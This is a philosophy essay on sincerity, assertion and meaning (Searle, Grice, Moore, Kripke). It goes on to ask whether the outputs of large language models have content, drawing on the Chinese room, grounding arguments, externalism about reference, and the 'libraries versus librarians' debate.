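The sincerity condition does not explain what turns a noise into a statement. The woman in Leeds might say "It is raining" to test a microphone while she could see that it was raining. She would have the belief and say the words, but she would not be telling anyone that it was raining.

In *Intentionality*, Searle dealt with this by identifying states of mind at two levels. One is the state the utterance expresses, here the woman's belief. The other is the intention with which she produces the sounds. He called this an intention in action, roughly the trying that is part of doing something, as opposed to a plan made beforehand. The woman may decide on the stairs to tell her flatmate about the rain, but she has the intention in action only while she is telling her.

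An intention in action refers to its own effects. If the woman tries to raise her arm and somebody else lifts it for her, her arm has gone up but she has not carried out her intention, because the intention did not make it go up. The University of Western Ontario's *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a summary of Searle's theory, applies this to speech. When the woman says "It is raining" and means it, her intention has two conditions of satisfaction:

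1. The intention causes her to produce the sounds "It is raining".
2. Those sounds themselves have a condition of satisfaction, with the word-to-world direction of fit, namely that it is raining.

When she tests the microphone, only the first condition is part of what she intends. Searle summed up meaning something as imposing "conditions of satisfaction on conditions of satisfaction". When she means what she says, she intends to produce the sounds and also gives them a condition of their own to meet.

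The second condition requires the sounds to be true *if* it is raining, but it does not require rain. If she has mistaken the spray from a neighbour's hose for rain, she has still made a statement, as she intended, but the statement is false.

The belief and the utterance now have the same condition of satisfaction:

$$\text{Bel(it is raining) is true} \iff \text{it is raining} \iff \text{her utterance is true}$$

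This is how, on Searle's account, the utterance comes to express that belief and no other. (Requests and promises are slightly more complicated. If you want the window shut, your desire is fulfilled when someone shuts it for any reason at all. Your request is granted only if the hearer shuts it at least partly because you asked.)

The liar in Leeds has the same kind of intention in action as the woman. He produces the same sounds and means them to be true if it is raining. Otherwise he would not be saying anything he takes to be false. But he thinks it is dry, so he lacks the belief that it is raining. He therefore meant what he said in the sense that he was not just testing a microphone, but he did not mean it sincerely.

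He also intends his brother to believe him. Searle kept this intention separate from the one that gives the words their meaning. A man who writes "It rained all day" in a diary he will burn tomorrow means something by it, though he does not expect anyone to read it.

### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, and intending to do something is only one example. Searle held that beliefs and desires have this property in their own right, which he called original or intrinsic intentionality. Words have only derived intentionality, since the ink in the word "rouge" is about nothing until French speakers treat it as a word for red. A word works only because people collectively accept it as having a certain role, whereas a screwdriver, in the University of Western Ontario's comparison, works because of its shape and would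 work even if nobody agreed what it was for.

Searle (1983), in *Meaning*, a chapter of *Intentionality*, based his account of meaning on biology. He regarded states like belief as part of an animal's life history, like digestion. He thought that many species perceive and act intentionally, and that primates have beliefs and desires, but that perhaps only humans have language. If so, we can explain what a speaker means in terms of beliefs and intentions without being circular, because creatures had beliefs and intentions before any could speak.

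Searle's work moved from speech acts to the mind, although he thought that language depends on the mind. Klawitter explains in *Intentionality of perception* that this order was only a way of teaching the subject. Searle used statements and orders to introduce beliefs and desires because readers already know how statements and orders work.

Donald Davidson disputed this order, arguing that a creature can have beliefs only if it can interpret the speech of others. Daniel Dennett rejected original intentionality. He argued that human minds get their intentionality from the natural selection that produced them, much as an artefact gets its purpose from its designer. The distinction was still very influential, and Searle relied on it in his Chinese room argument against the idea that a computer could understand language just by running a program.

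According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John* (1998), Searle held that a state of mind has conditions of satisfaction only in relation to many other states, and only against a background of skills that do not themselves represent anything. The conditions of satisfaction of words also depend on more than dictionary meanings. In one of his examples, a person who is told to cut the grass and uses a cake knife has not done what was asked, though no definition of "cut" mentions lawnmowers.

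### Grice and the captured soldier

The British philosopher Paul Grice had already tried to explain meaning by intentions in 1957, but the intentions he had in mind were aimed at a hearer. On his definition, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to produce some effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that very intention. For an ordinary statement, the woman in Leeds intends:

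1. that her flatmate come to believe that it is raining;
2. that her flatmate recognise that she intends this;
3. that her flatmate come to believe it at least partly because she recognises it.

The third clause separates telling people things from merely getting them to believe things. Searle (1965), in *What is a speech act?*, imagined trying to get you to believe that he is French. He could speak French all the time, dress in the French manner and show wild enthusiasm for de Gaulle, but this would probably fail if you realised what he was trying to do. Or he could tell you that he is French, which is supposed to work through your realising what he wants you to believe.

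Searle admired the definition but thought it left out the meaning of the words. He imagined an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War. The soldier wants them to believe he is a German officer so that they will let him go. He knows only one line of German, from a poem he learned at school, so he says "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?" and hopes the Italians know less German than he does.

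He intends them to believe that he is a German officer, and to believe it because they recognise that he is trying to tell them so. By Grice's definition, he means that he is a German officer. But the line means "Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?", and it seems wrong to say that he means anything else by it. Searle concluded that what we can mean depends partly on what our words mean, and that a speaker who uses words literally must intend the hearer to recognise the intention through the rules of the language.

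Grice could insist that the soldier does mean that he is a German officer. The Open University's *Searle's objection* suggests a more attractive reply, which is to require that the speaker's intentions agree with what the *speaker thinks* the words mean. The soldier knows that his line of poetry does not mean "I am a German officer", so under the amended definition he does not mean that either. The definition still refers only to the mind of the individual speaker.

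We can change the story to choose between this and Searle's version. Suppose an army instructor had told the soldier that the line meant "I am a German officer", and the soldier believed it. The Open University reports that people disagree about whether the soldier would then have meant that. Grice answered Searle in 1969 with a different case. A little girl learning French wrongly thinks that a certain French sentence means "Help yourself to a piece of cake." An adult who knows about her mistake says the sentence to her, and she takes some cake. Grice thought the adult meant what the girl took the sentence to mean, whatever it means in French.

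The cake example seems to me more persuasive than the soldier example, at least about what a *speaker* can mean. But it does not help much with what words mean. Grice's amended definition mentions beliefs about the meanings of words, so anyone who wants to explain all meaning by states of mind has to explain those meanings too.

Searle also thought Grice was wrong to define what a speaker means by the effect the speaker intends to have on a hearer. Witnesses sometimes state the truth because they think it their duty, without caring whether anyone believes them. Grice later allowed the speaker to intend something easier to achieve, that the hearer think the speaker *believes* it is raining. But a stubborn witness might not care about that either, and the man with the diary has no hearer at all.

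### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining but I do not believe it." Yet what the sentence describes is possible, since rain often falls without people indoors knowing. The woman in Leeds could say of the liar, "It is raining but he does not believe it", and be right. He could say the next day, "It was raining but I did not believe it." The absurdity arises only when the sentence is in the first person and the present tense, so it can't come from a contradiction in the content.

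Searle treated the absurdity of saying "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" as evidence that statements express beliefs. The speaker expresses a belief in the first half of the sentence and denies having it in the second. Other speech acts can produce the same absurdity, as in "I promise to come but I do not intend to." A liar avoids the absurdity by not saying that he lacks the belief he expresses.

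This is a neat explanation, but it only covers speech. There also seems to be something wrong with *thinking* that it is raining and that one does not believe it, even if one never says so. Write $B$ for "I believe that" and $p$ for "it is raining". Anyone who believes both halves of the sentence believes the first half:

$$B(p \wedge \neg Bp)\ \Rightarrow\ Bp$$

But if $Bp$ is true, then $\neg Bp$, the second half of what the person believes, is false. So $p \wedge \neg Bp$ can be true, but not while the person believes it. This argument doesn't involve expression. Its only assumption is that someone who believes two things together believes each of them.

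The argument also applies to speech if we add that a speaker who makes a statement presents herself as believing it. Hearers of Moore's sentence then see at once that the speaker can't be both sincere and right. That addition is close to what Searle meant by expressing a belief, so Moore's sentence gives his account some support. Knowledge may matter too, since "It is raining but I don't know that it is" also sounds wrong. Some philosophers have inferred from this that anyone who makes a statement presents herself as knowing it.

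### What a liar expresses

If a man looked grief-stricken but felt no grief, in ordinary English we would say that he was pretending, not that his face expressed his grief. It is therefore not obvious that the liar in Leeds expresses a belief that he does not have. Searle used the idea of expression to explain other features of speech acts but did not explain the idea itself.

In 1969 Searle held that a statement *counts as* an expression of belief, much as moving a piece in a certain way counts as checkmate. This suggests that the rules of language determine whether a statement expresses belief, whatever the speaker believes. *Expressing an Intentional State* objects that it is hard to see how anyone could break, or even follow, a rule of this form, such as Searle's example that a greeting counts as a courteous recognition of the person one greets. Defining a liar's statement as an expression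 of belief also does not tell us what the expression consists in, so it is not enough to reply that some rules define an activity, as the rule for checkmate does, instead of telling people how to behave.

Kent Bach and Robert Harnish (1979) held that to express a state of mind is to intend the hearer to take one's utterance as a reason to think that one has it. This definition explains how the liar can express a belief he lacks, since he clearly intends his brother to take his utterance that way. But like Grice's account, it requires a hearer, so it has the same difficulty with diaries.

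Mitchell Green, in *Self-Expression* (2007), reserved "expressing one's belief" for cases in which the belief exists and one's behaviour shows it. An insincere act can still be *expressive of* belief, as an actor's scream can be expressive of terror the actor doesn't feel. On this view, the woman in Leeds expresses her belief, and the liar only says something expressive of belief. Much of the disagreement with Searle is then about words, but the distinction is worth keeping because when we ask whether an utterance expresses a belief, we may be asking what kind of utterance it is or what is going on in the speaker.

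A more radical alternative is to define assertion in terms of commitment rather than belief. Robert Brandom, for example, held that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it if others challenge it, and to license them to repeat it on one's authority. The liar makes this commitment as fully as the woman does, so if his brother asks how he knows that it is raining, he is obliged to answer.

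Commitment also explains why we can take back what we say. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, you can retract on Wednesday a claim you made on Monday, but you can't retract a punch. After you retract the claim, it is still true that you made it, but you are no longer committed to it.

Searle partly held this view himself. He said that the point of a statement is to commit the speaker to its truth, and he thought that lying was impossible without such a commitment. In *Semiotics as a Theory of Representation*, he gave an example from Oxford, where he had been at Christ Church. If he walked down the street in a Balliol tie to make people think he was a Balliol man, he would be deceiving them but not lying. If someone then asked whether he was a member of Balliol and he said yes, he would be lying.

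It can be unclear whether a speaker has made the commitment. For example, an advertiser might say that Miracle Cream reversed hair loss in Bob, Mike and Fred, no doubt hoping that you will expect the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that whether he has asserted that the cream will work for you depends on whether you could call him a liar if he did not believe it would.

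The commitment account applies easily to people who speak for others. A press officer who announces that a bridge is safe commits the company that built it, even if she has no opinion about bridges. On Searle's account, her announcement expresses a belief, so we have to ask whose belief it is. But a person can take responsibility for something's being so without asserting it. A roofer who guarantees a roof for ten years has to pay if it leaks, but he may expect one roof in twenty to leak and set money aside for that. A commitment theorist can reply that the roofer promises compensation and does not undertake to defend the claim that this roof will stay dry.

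Moore's sentence does not refute the commitment account either. A woman who says "It is raining but I do not believe it" invites people to rely on her word and then gives them a reason not to. That is self-defeating even if asserting is only making a commitment. The two accounts differ most over what a hearer may conclude. When someone commits himself to the truth of a claim, we know what we can hold him to but not yet what he thinks.

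### From what people say to what they believe

People nevertheless infer beliefs from statements all the time, usually correctly. Saul Kripke's disquotation principle, which made trouble over Lois Lane, says when the inference is safe. In "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979), he stated it for normal speakers of English:

> A normal English speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p" believes that p.

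A normal speaker uses the words of the sentence as English speakers generally do, so the principle does not apply to a child who thinks "raining" means "windy". Reflection excludes slips of the tongue and answers given without thinking. Sincerity excludes liars, actors and people being sarcastic. The sentence in place of "p" must also not contain words like "I" and "here", because a person who assents to "I am hungry" does not thereby believe that you are hungry.

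Kripke also considered a stronger principle, on which a normal speaker who is not reticent believes that p if, *and only if*, he is disposed to assent to "p" sincerely and on reflection. If such a speaker refuses to assent, then by this principle he lacks the belief.

Kripke showed that these principles create a problem, even though they seem obvious. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears wonderful things about a distant city called "Londres" and sincerely says "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to an ugly part of London, where he learns English from his neighbours without translating it from French. He sees no beauty around him and sincerely says "London is not pretty." He never finds out that London is Londres, and he continues to assent to the French sentence.

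We can infer from a French version of the disquotation principle, together with ordinary translation, that Pierre believes that London is pretty. We can infer from the English version that he believes that London is not pretty. So Pierre has contradictory beliefs. Yet he may be an excellent logician, and he couldn't discover his mistake by logic alone because he lacks a fact about geography.

Under the stronger principle, since Pierre is not disposed to assent to "London is pretty", it is not the case that he believes that London is pretty. But we have just concluded from his French that he does believe it. We have now contradicted ourselves, and this contradiction is harder to attribute to Pierre.

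Pierre still assents to "Londres est jolie" for the same reasons as before he moved, and had he stayed in France we would have no doubt that he believed it, so it is hard to say that he has given up his old belief. It is also hard to deny his new belief, since he says the same things about London as his neighbours, who know the city well. Descriptions helped with Superman and Clark Kent, and Pierre could similarly think of Londres as the beautiful city he heard about and of London as the place where he lives. But Kripke replied that Pierre might have the same description in both languages, such as "the capital of England" and "la capitale de l'Angleterre". Pierre would then have to be unaware that England is Angleterre, which raises the same puzzle about the country.

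Kripke's puzzle can also arise without translation. In another of his cases, Peter hears of a pianist named Paderewski and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent." He later hears of a Polish statesman named Paderewski and, doubting that politicians have musical talent, assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent." The pianist and the statesman were the same man. Kripke did not offer a solution. He thought that such cases strain our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs, and that it was therefore rash to use reports like those about Lois Lane to refute a theory of names.

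Pierre's case raises doubts about *which* belief a sincere speaker has, but not about whether he has one, because the principle already requires sincerity. In Searle's sense, to assent sincerely is to have the belief one expresses. We would therefore have to know that someone had a belief before we could apply the principle, and we could use it only to decide how to report that belief. If we instead called assent sincere whenever there was no intention to deceive, a railway station loudspeaker announcing rain would meet the condition. Only the requirement that the speaker be a normal speaker of English would then prevent us from concluding that the loudspeaker believes it is raining.

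## Whether a model's words have content

On Searle's account, the woman in Leeds makes a statement by intending her sounds to be true if it is raining. But no person had such an intention for the language model's "It is raining." If the model has no intentions either, its sentence may be no more about rain than a damp patch on a wall that happens to spell the same words.

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, turn this worry into an argument with two premises:

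1. Words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever or whatever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models do not have such intentions.

They conclude that everything a language model outputs is meaningless, however sensible it looks.

### The argument from intention

Hattangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what Sita said was false, because she meant the animal. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her hearers had good reason to think she meant the cricket bat.

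Many sentences leave something open in a similar way. If Sita says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres, she is right if she is comparing him with other children his age, but wrong if with people in general. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them.

Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that no string of letters means anything by itself, even if the sentence is unambiguous. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto and may be about a car in London, and infinitely many possible languages would give the same letters other meanings. A speaker has to be using a particular language, and they hold that this too takes an intention. The intention need not be conscious, since small children talk without any idea of a linguistic convention. Sita has one concept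 for the animal and another for the cricket bat. She intends to talk about the animal, in the sense they require, if a thought containing the first concept explains why she said "bat".

They argue that language models lack even these modest intentions. A model's tokens are often not units of meaning, and "bat" enters the model as the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. A network of the same design can learn from brain scans or protein data, and nothing in the numbers shows that they stand for words. Training rewards prediction, so if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens go together. Finally, sampling is partly random, so a model may give correct directions to New York University on one run and wrong ones on the next. When Sita gives directions, she can choose between different wordings, but they all express what she believes.

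The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the number is the same only at the input. The activations for "bat" can differ a lot between a passage about caves and one about cricket. Hattangadi and Schoubye add that one could interpret any set of such activations in many ways. But the same is true of the firing of nerve cells. The randomness is a better reason for doubt, at least about some outputs. The model without weather data gave "raining" a probability of only 50 per cent, so it is hard to believe that a thought about rain explains the output. The model that had retrieved a weather report would produce "raining" on almost every run, because of the report.

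People learn things from chatbots every day, which is surprising if the output is meaningless. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that readers supply the meaning. If an ant crawling through sand left a trail that looked like Sita's sentence, she would probably read it without thinking, but on reflection she would agree that it meant nothing. When we pretend that a competent speaker produced such marks, we give them what Hattangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning". Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. You take "bat" to mean the animal because the sentence then answers your question and teaches you something, while taking it to mean the sports equipment would make the sentence obviously false.

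This describes well enough how we read the output, but it doesn't explain why reading it this way is so useful. Anyone who treated ant trails as testimony would seldom learn anything, but the chatbot's sentence depends on a vast amount of writing by people who knew about bats.

### The Chinese room

Searle introduced the Chinese room argument in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), an article about software that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. A good program would answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

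Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to match characters by their shapes and to choose which characters to pass out in return. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and what he passes out answers, but he knows none of this. He eventually follows the rules so well that nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He still does not understand a word of Chinese, because nobody can learn what symbols are about from rules that mention only their shapes. A computer programmed with these rules would only be following them too, so Searle concluded that running the program is not enough for understanding.

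In the "systems reply", defenders of the program argued that Searle does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of Searle, rules and scrap paper does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he would still not understand Chinese.

Even if Searle doesn't understand the language, it doesn't follow that nothing inside him does. A laptop that emulates an old games console can run games that its own operating system cannot. Similarly, a system that Searle carried out in his head might have abilities he lacked. Our intuitions about such a case are also hard to trust. A model with a hundred billion weights needs roughly a hundred billion multiplications for each token, so a man who did one every second would take more than 3,000 years to produce the first word of "It is raining",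 and few of us have a reliable sense of what a process like that could understand.

According to the "robot reply", the program fails to understand only because it has no contact with the things the story is about, and it would understand if it had a robot's body with cameras and arms. Searle pointed out that anyone who replies this way concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He also answered by imagining himself inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese characters would come from a camera, and some that he passed out would move the arms, but he would not know this and would understand no more than before. This second answer has the same weakness as his answer about memorising the rules, because the robot might understand something that the man in its head does not.

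Even if Searle was right about understanding, the slips of paper that come out of the room could still have meaning. He accepted that symbols in a computer have meaning for the people who program it and read its output. This is derived intentionality, which he also attributed to ink on paper. A slip with the Chinese for "He did not eat it" would correctly answer the question even if nobody in the room understood it.

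### Training on text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because it observes only form. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains, they defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. They defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker is trying to communicate. In their best-known example, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers and learns to predict their messages. It can take one speaker's place in small talk, but when the other is attacked by a bear and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus does not know what bears or sticks are.

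This is a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) called the grounding problem. If you try to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, each definition only leads you to more words you don't understand. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position, though it learns from much more text than a dictionary contains.

Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus example no longer reliably shows what they can do. Bender and Koller could reply that this advice comes from patterns in text. But their argument is about what a model can *learn*, and people can use words whose meaning they have not learned. Suppose Sita overhears the sentence about the bat and later says, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", without knowing which kind of bat it was. Hattangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that the original speaker's intention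 determines what she has reported. They think such cases are rare among people, but a language model might depend on people's words in this way all the time.

### Borrowing a name

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) defend this possibility in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They argue against the assumption that referring to something requires knowledge of it or contact with it. In their example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a sentence that wrongly credits Peano with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. His claim is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the result, but it is still about Peano. Luke has never met Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. His word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back, through other people, to Peano.

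Kripke and Hilary Putnam popularized this view of reference, called externalism, in the 1970s. Putnam observed that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet they say something false when they point at an elm and say "That's a beech". Their word "beech" refers to beeches partly because they rely on experts to identify those trees. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the text a model learns from is more than form, because its words already have a history of use. A model that learned "Peano" from the same sentence as Luke could inherit the name's reference in the same way.

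Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer, because reference may require the model to belong to the community whose words it uses. It may also require an intention. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he got it from. If you hear about Napoleon and decide to call your pet aardvark "Napoleon", you have not inherited the name's reference. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention must be very slight, since children manage it, and they leave open whether language models have it. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but insist on the intention, so they still deny that the model's words refer.

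Other philosophers deny the first premise more directly. Koch (2025) argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that model-generated names can refer through such chains without any mental states in the model. On Millière and Buckner's account of his argument, Kripke included the intention to ensure that later uses of a name continue earlier ones, and a model's design ensures this anyway, because developers build it to reproduce patterns in human writing. Kripke's aardvark is less of a problem for this proposal than one might expect. If a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon should eat, a good model will recommend ants and termites. It is designed to continue the text in its context window as well as patterns from its training, and here that text introduces a new use of the name.

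Jessica Pepp (2025) thinks we do not need a substitute for the intention. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, she appeals to involuntary uses of names and to young children, and argues that repeating a name mechanically can be enough to preserve its reference. Emma Borg (2025) argues that a model's output gets its content through deference to the linguistic community, although the model has no original intentionality. She means the content of the sentence type, which is what the words mean in English no matter who produces them. But the English meaning of "It is raining" does not include Leeds or a Tuesday afternoon. The context must supply the place and time, and here the user's question presumably does. Hattangadi and Schoubye allow for this when they say that a model's use of "tall" is indeterminate unless it piggybacks on a prompt. This exception is large, since most chatbot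 output is a reply to someone.

One can accept that a model's output is meaningful without accepting that its names are connected to human chains of communication. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies this connection but holds that the model's sentences can still be true or false.

Hattangadi and Schoubye raise a further difficulty about ambiguous names. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and they object that if a famous boxer is the main source of the name in the training data, a model's "Muhammad" will refer to the boxer even when the output is about some other Muhammad's credit score. This is a good objection to a theory that assigns each name one referent for all occasions, but the history of a particular output can be more specific. Here it includes the customer's record in the context window, which is where the credit score comes from. Similarly, when a model answers a question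 about bats, the flying mammals, removing every text about cricket from its training data would probably leave the answer unchanged, while removing the zoology would not. That is a reason to say that the output continues the use of "bat" as a word for the animal. The history may not always decide between two meanings, but a sentence that is indeterminate between them is still not meaningless.

### Functions and conceptual roles

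Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), argues that we should apply theories of what gives words their content, instead of first asking whether models have contentful minds. Ruth Millikan, who developed one such theory, held that linguistic forms have functions, much as hearts do. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals have gone on having hearts. People go on saying "It is raining" because it often enough gives hearers a true belief about rain, which is useful to both speaker and hearer. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a new copy of the sentence still has its usual function even if it informs nobody.

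If a model's sentence counts as a copy in the relevant sense, it has this function without the model intending anything, so the first premise is false. A parrot's "It is raining" would presumably have content too, which some people will find hard to accept. But the view gives the right result for the station's recording, and it does not require the parrot to know anything about the weather.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), reject the assumption that meaning depends on a connection with objects. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although there are no such machines. On their view, what matters is a concept's role in relation to other concepts, and text is full of evidence about that. The easiest cases are logical words. One can say what "and" means by giving the inferences that go with it:

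$$\frac{A \qquad B}{A \wedge B} \qquad\qquad \frac{A \wedge B}{A} \qquad\qquad \frac{A \wedge B}{B}$$

If a model's outputs conform to these rules, then perhaps its "and" means what ours does.

Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that the rules describe a structure that many things have. If two switches are wired in series with a lamp, the lamp is on exactly when both switches are on, but the lamp does not mean "and". For the rules to be about conjunction, $A$ and $B$ must stand for things that can be true or false, and Hattangadi and Schoubye have already argued that a model's sentences cannot be. This reply depends on the rest of their case, because if "It is raining" and "It is cold" get their content in some other way, the objection to "It is raining and it is cold" no longer applies.

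Ordinary nouns are harder for the theory to explain. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have made the same inferences with the word "water" but used it for different liquids. So a word's inferential role can be at most part of its content. Millière and Buckner also doubt whether the statistical relations in a model amount to the inferential roles that the theory requires.

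Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière try to solve the grounding problem itself, arguing that a model trained on text can still have internal states that are about the world. They accept that the text connects the model to the world causally, since people wrote it in response to the world, but they think that for a state to be about something, it must also have the *function* of carrying information about that thing. Training a model to predict the next token gives its internal states functions that concern only text. In post-training, however, raters prefer factually accurate answers. If they reward "Canberra" over "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, training favours whatever internal states led to "Canberra", and it does so because of a fact about Australia. On this view, neither a camera nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient for grounding.

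This depends on what the raters reward, though. If they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, training may select states because they track what people find convincing. The proposal also awkwardly implies that post-training would make a great difference to whether the output means anything, even though base models, which have had no post-training, can also continue a text about Australia in intelligible English.

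### Models as libraries

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain how the words of any language model, base or not, could be meaningful even if the model had no attitudes. Their view, which they call "bibliotechnism", develops the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a "cultural technology" that, like libraries and printing presses, passes on what people have written without adding new ideas.

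When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word on her page has what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning, because a person with beliefs and intentions produced it directly. The same word in a printed copy of the biography has derivative meaning, which it gets from the word she wrote. Nobody needs to supervise the copying. If a page of the biography blows into a faulty photocopier that starts by accident, the copies are still about Shakespeare.

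A language model, however, produces sentences that nobody has written before, so it cannot simply be copying them. Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem through simpler programs. One picks single words from its training text at random. If it picks "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, since it is a copy of somebody's use of his name. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge the whole sentence meaningless, like words the wind has blown in sand, because nothing connects the words to each other. A second program takes a sentence and replaces any name in it with another. It might turn the Shakespeare sentence into "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful. The program takes the name from one place and the structure from another, and reliably preserves both.

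They then ask what a language model would have to preserve, and suggest intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language. Grammar is not enough, because a grammatical sentence can be as senseless as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." A model trained on intelligible text mostly produces intelligible text, but it would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. So a new sentence can get the meanings of its words from earlier uses and its unity from the model's sensitivity to intelligibility. Since false sentences can be intelligible, a model that invents facts still produces meaningful sentences.

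Hattangadi and Schoubye object that models are not really sensitive to intelligibility. A community could have a language with the same sentences as English, used in the same patterns, but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on their writing would end up with the same weights and produce the same output, so it must be responding to the patterns and not to what makes them intelligible. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page in either language, and Hattangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful. A photocopier responds only to ink, yet its copies have meaning because copying preserves the original's meaning. If the words on the original had meant something else, so would the words on the copy. The same could be true of a language model, although it is a much less faithful copier.

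### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald themselves found a problem that does not arise for photocopiers. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under that name while they tried to guess who it was. According to the output, "Marion Starlight" was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, and played a critical role in the Revolution. Starlight became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed during the Thermidorian Reaction.

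"Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody had ever used that name for him, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training data. A library could not give him a new name in this way. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts, so even the things it names are new. Lederman and Mahowald do not report a trial of this task, but infer from related experiments that models could do it.

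They consider four ways in which human intentions might still supply the reference:

- *Raters.* People who rank outputs in post-training might give the model's words their connection with the world. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that a model without this training could do the task well enough for its names to have an equal claim to refer.
- *Developers.* A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names.
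- *The user.* Whoever wrote the prompt may intend the new name to refer to the person whom the text describes. But suppose a program that strings words together at random happened to produce the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.
- *Readers.* Perhaps words mean what someone could learn by interpreting them. But if a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, you could learn about the weather from the croak, and it would still not be a word of English.

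The answer about the user is the least convincing. On their own account, a sentence that a random-word program produces by chance is meaningless. If such a program wrote the request, the model would be responding to something meaningless, and it is not obvious that its reply would name anybody. In the actual case, a person asked for a made-up name and a description to go with it.

Ordinary software also names new things. If you complain to a gas company, its software may give your complaint the number 48213. No person chose the number and the software has no intentions, but the number refers to your complaint because people have set up a practice of using such numbers as names. The request to ChatGPT set up a small practice of the same kind. The new name could then get its reference from the description, whose words have ordinary inherited meanings. This works well for the picture, since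 if the output is "I'll call the chimney Bram" and the picture has one chimney, "Bram" clearly refers to that chimney.

It works less well for Marion Starlight. Most of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon, who sat on the Committee of Public Safety with Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the name referred to Robespierre from the first sentence, something in the model must have singled him out before the text did. We can't tell from the output whether anything did, or whether it would count as an intention.

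Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest solution may be that models do have intentions, and that the puzzle is some evidence for this. They connect this solution with interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever attitudes explain its behaviour well enough. They also have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who keeps the inherited meanings and denies that the new names refer. This would affect very little of a chatbot's output, since hardly any of it involves a name the chatbot has just made up. It does conflict with how the text strikes us, which they count as some evidence of meaning. But fluent text can mislead us. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text as we see faces in clouds, and we may be similarly quick to suppose that a name refers to something.

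### Content without belief

There is a good case that ordinary outputs such as "It is raining" inherit their content, and this doesn't require the model to believe anything. The faulty photocopier, like the station's loudspeaker, has no beliefs, but its copies are still about Shakespeare. Even if Hattangadi and Schoubye's argument succeeded, it would not settle whether models have beliefs. One of its premises is that models lack the relevant attitudes, so it would be circular to use its conclusion, that models' words are meaningless, to show that they lack those attitudes.

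## What a system must be like to have beliefs and desires

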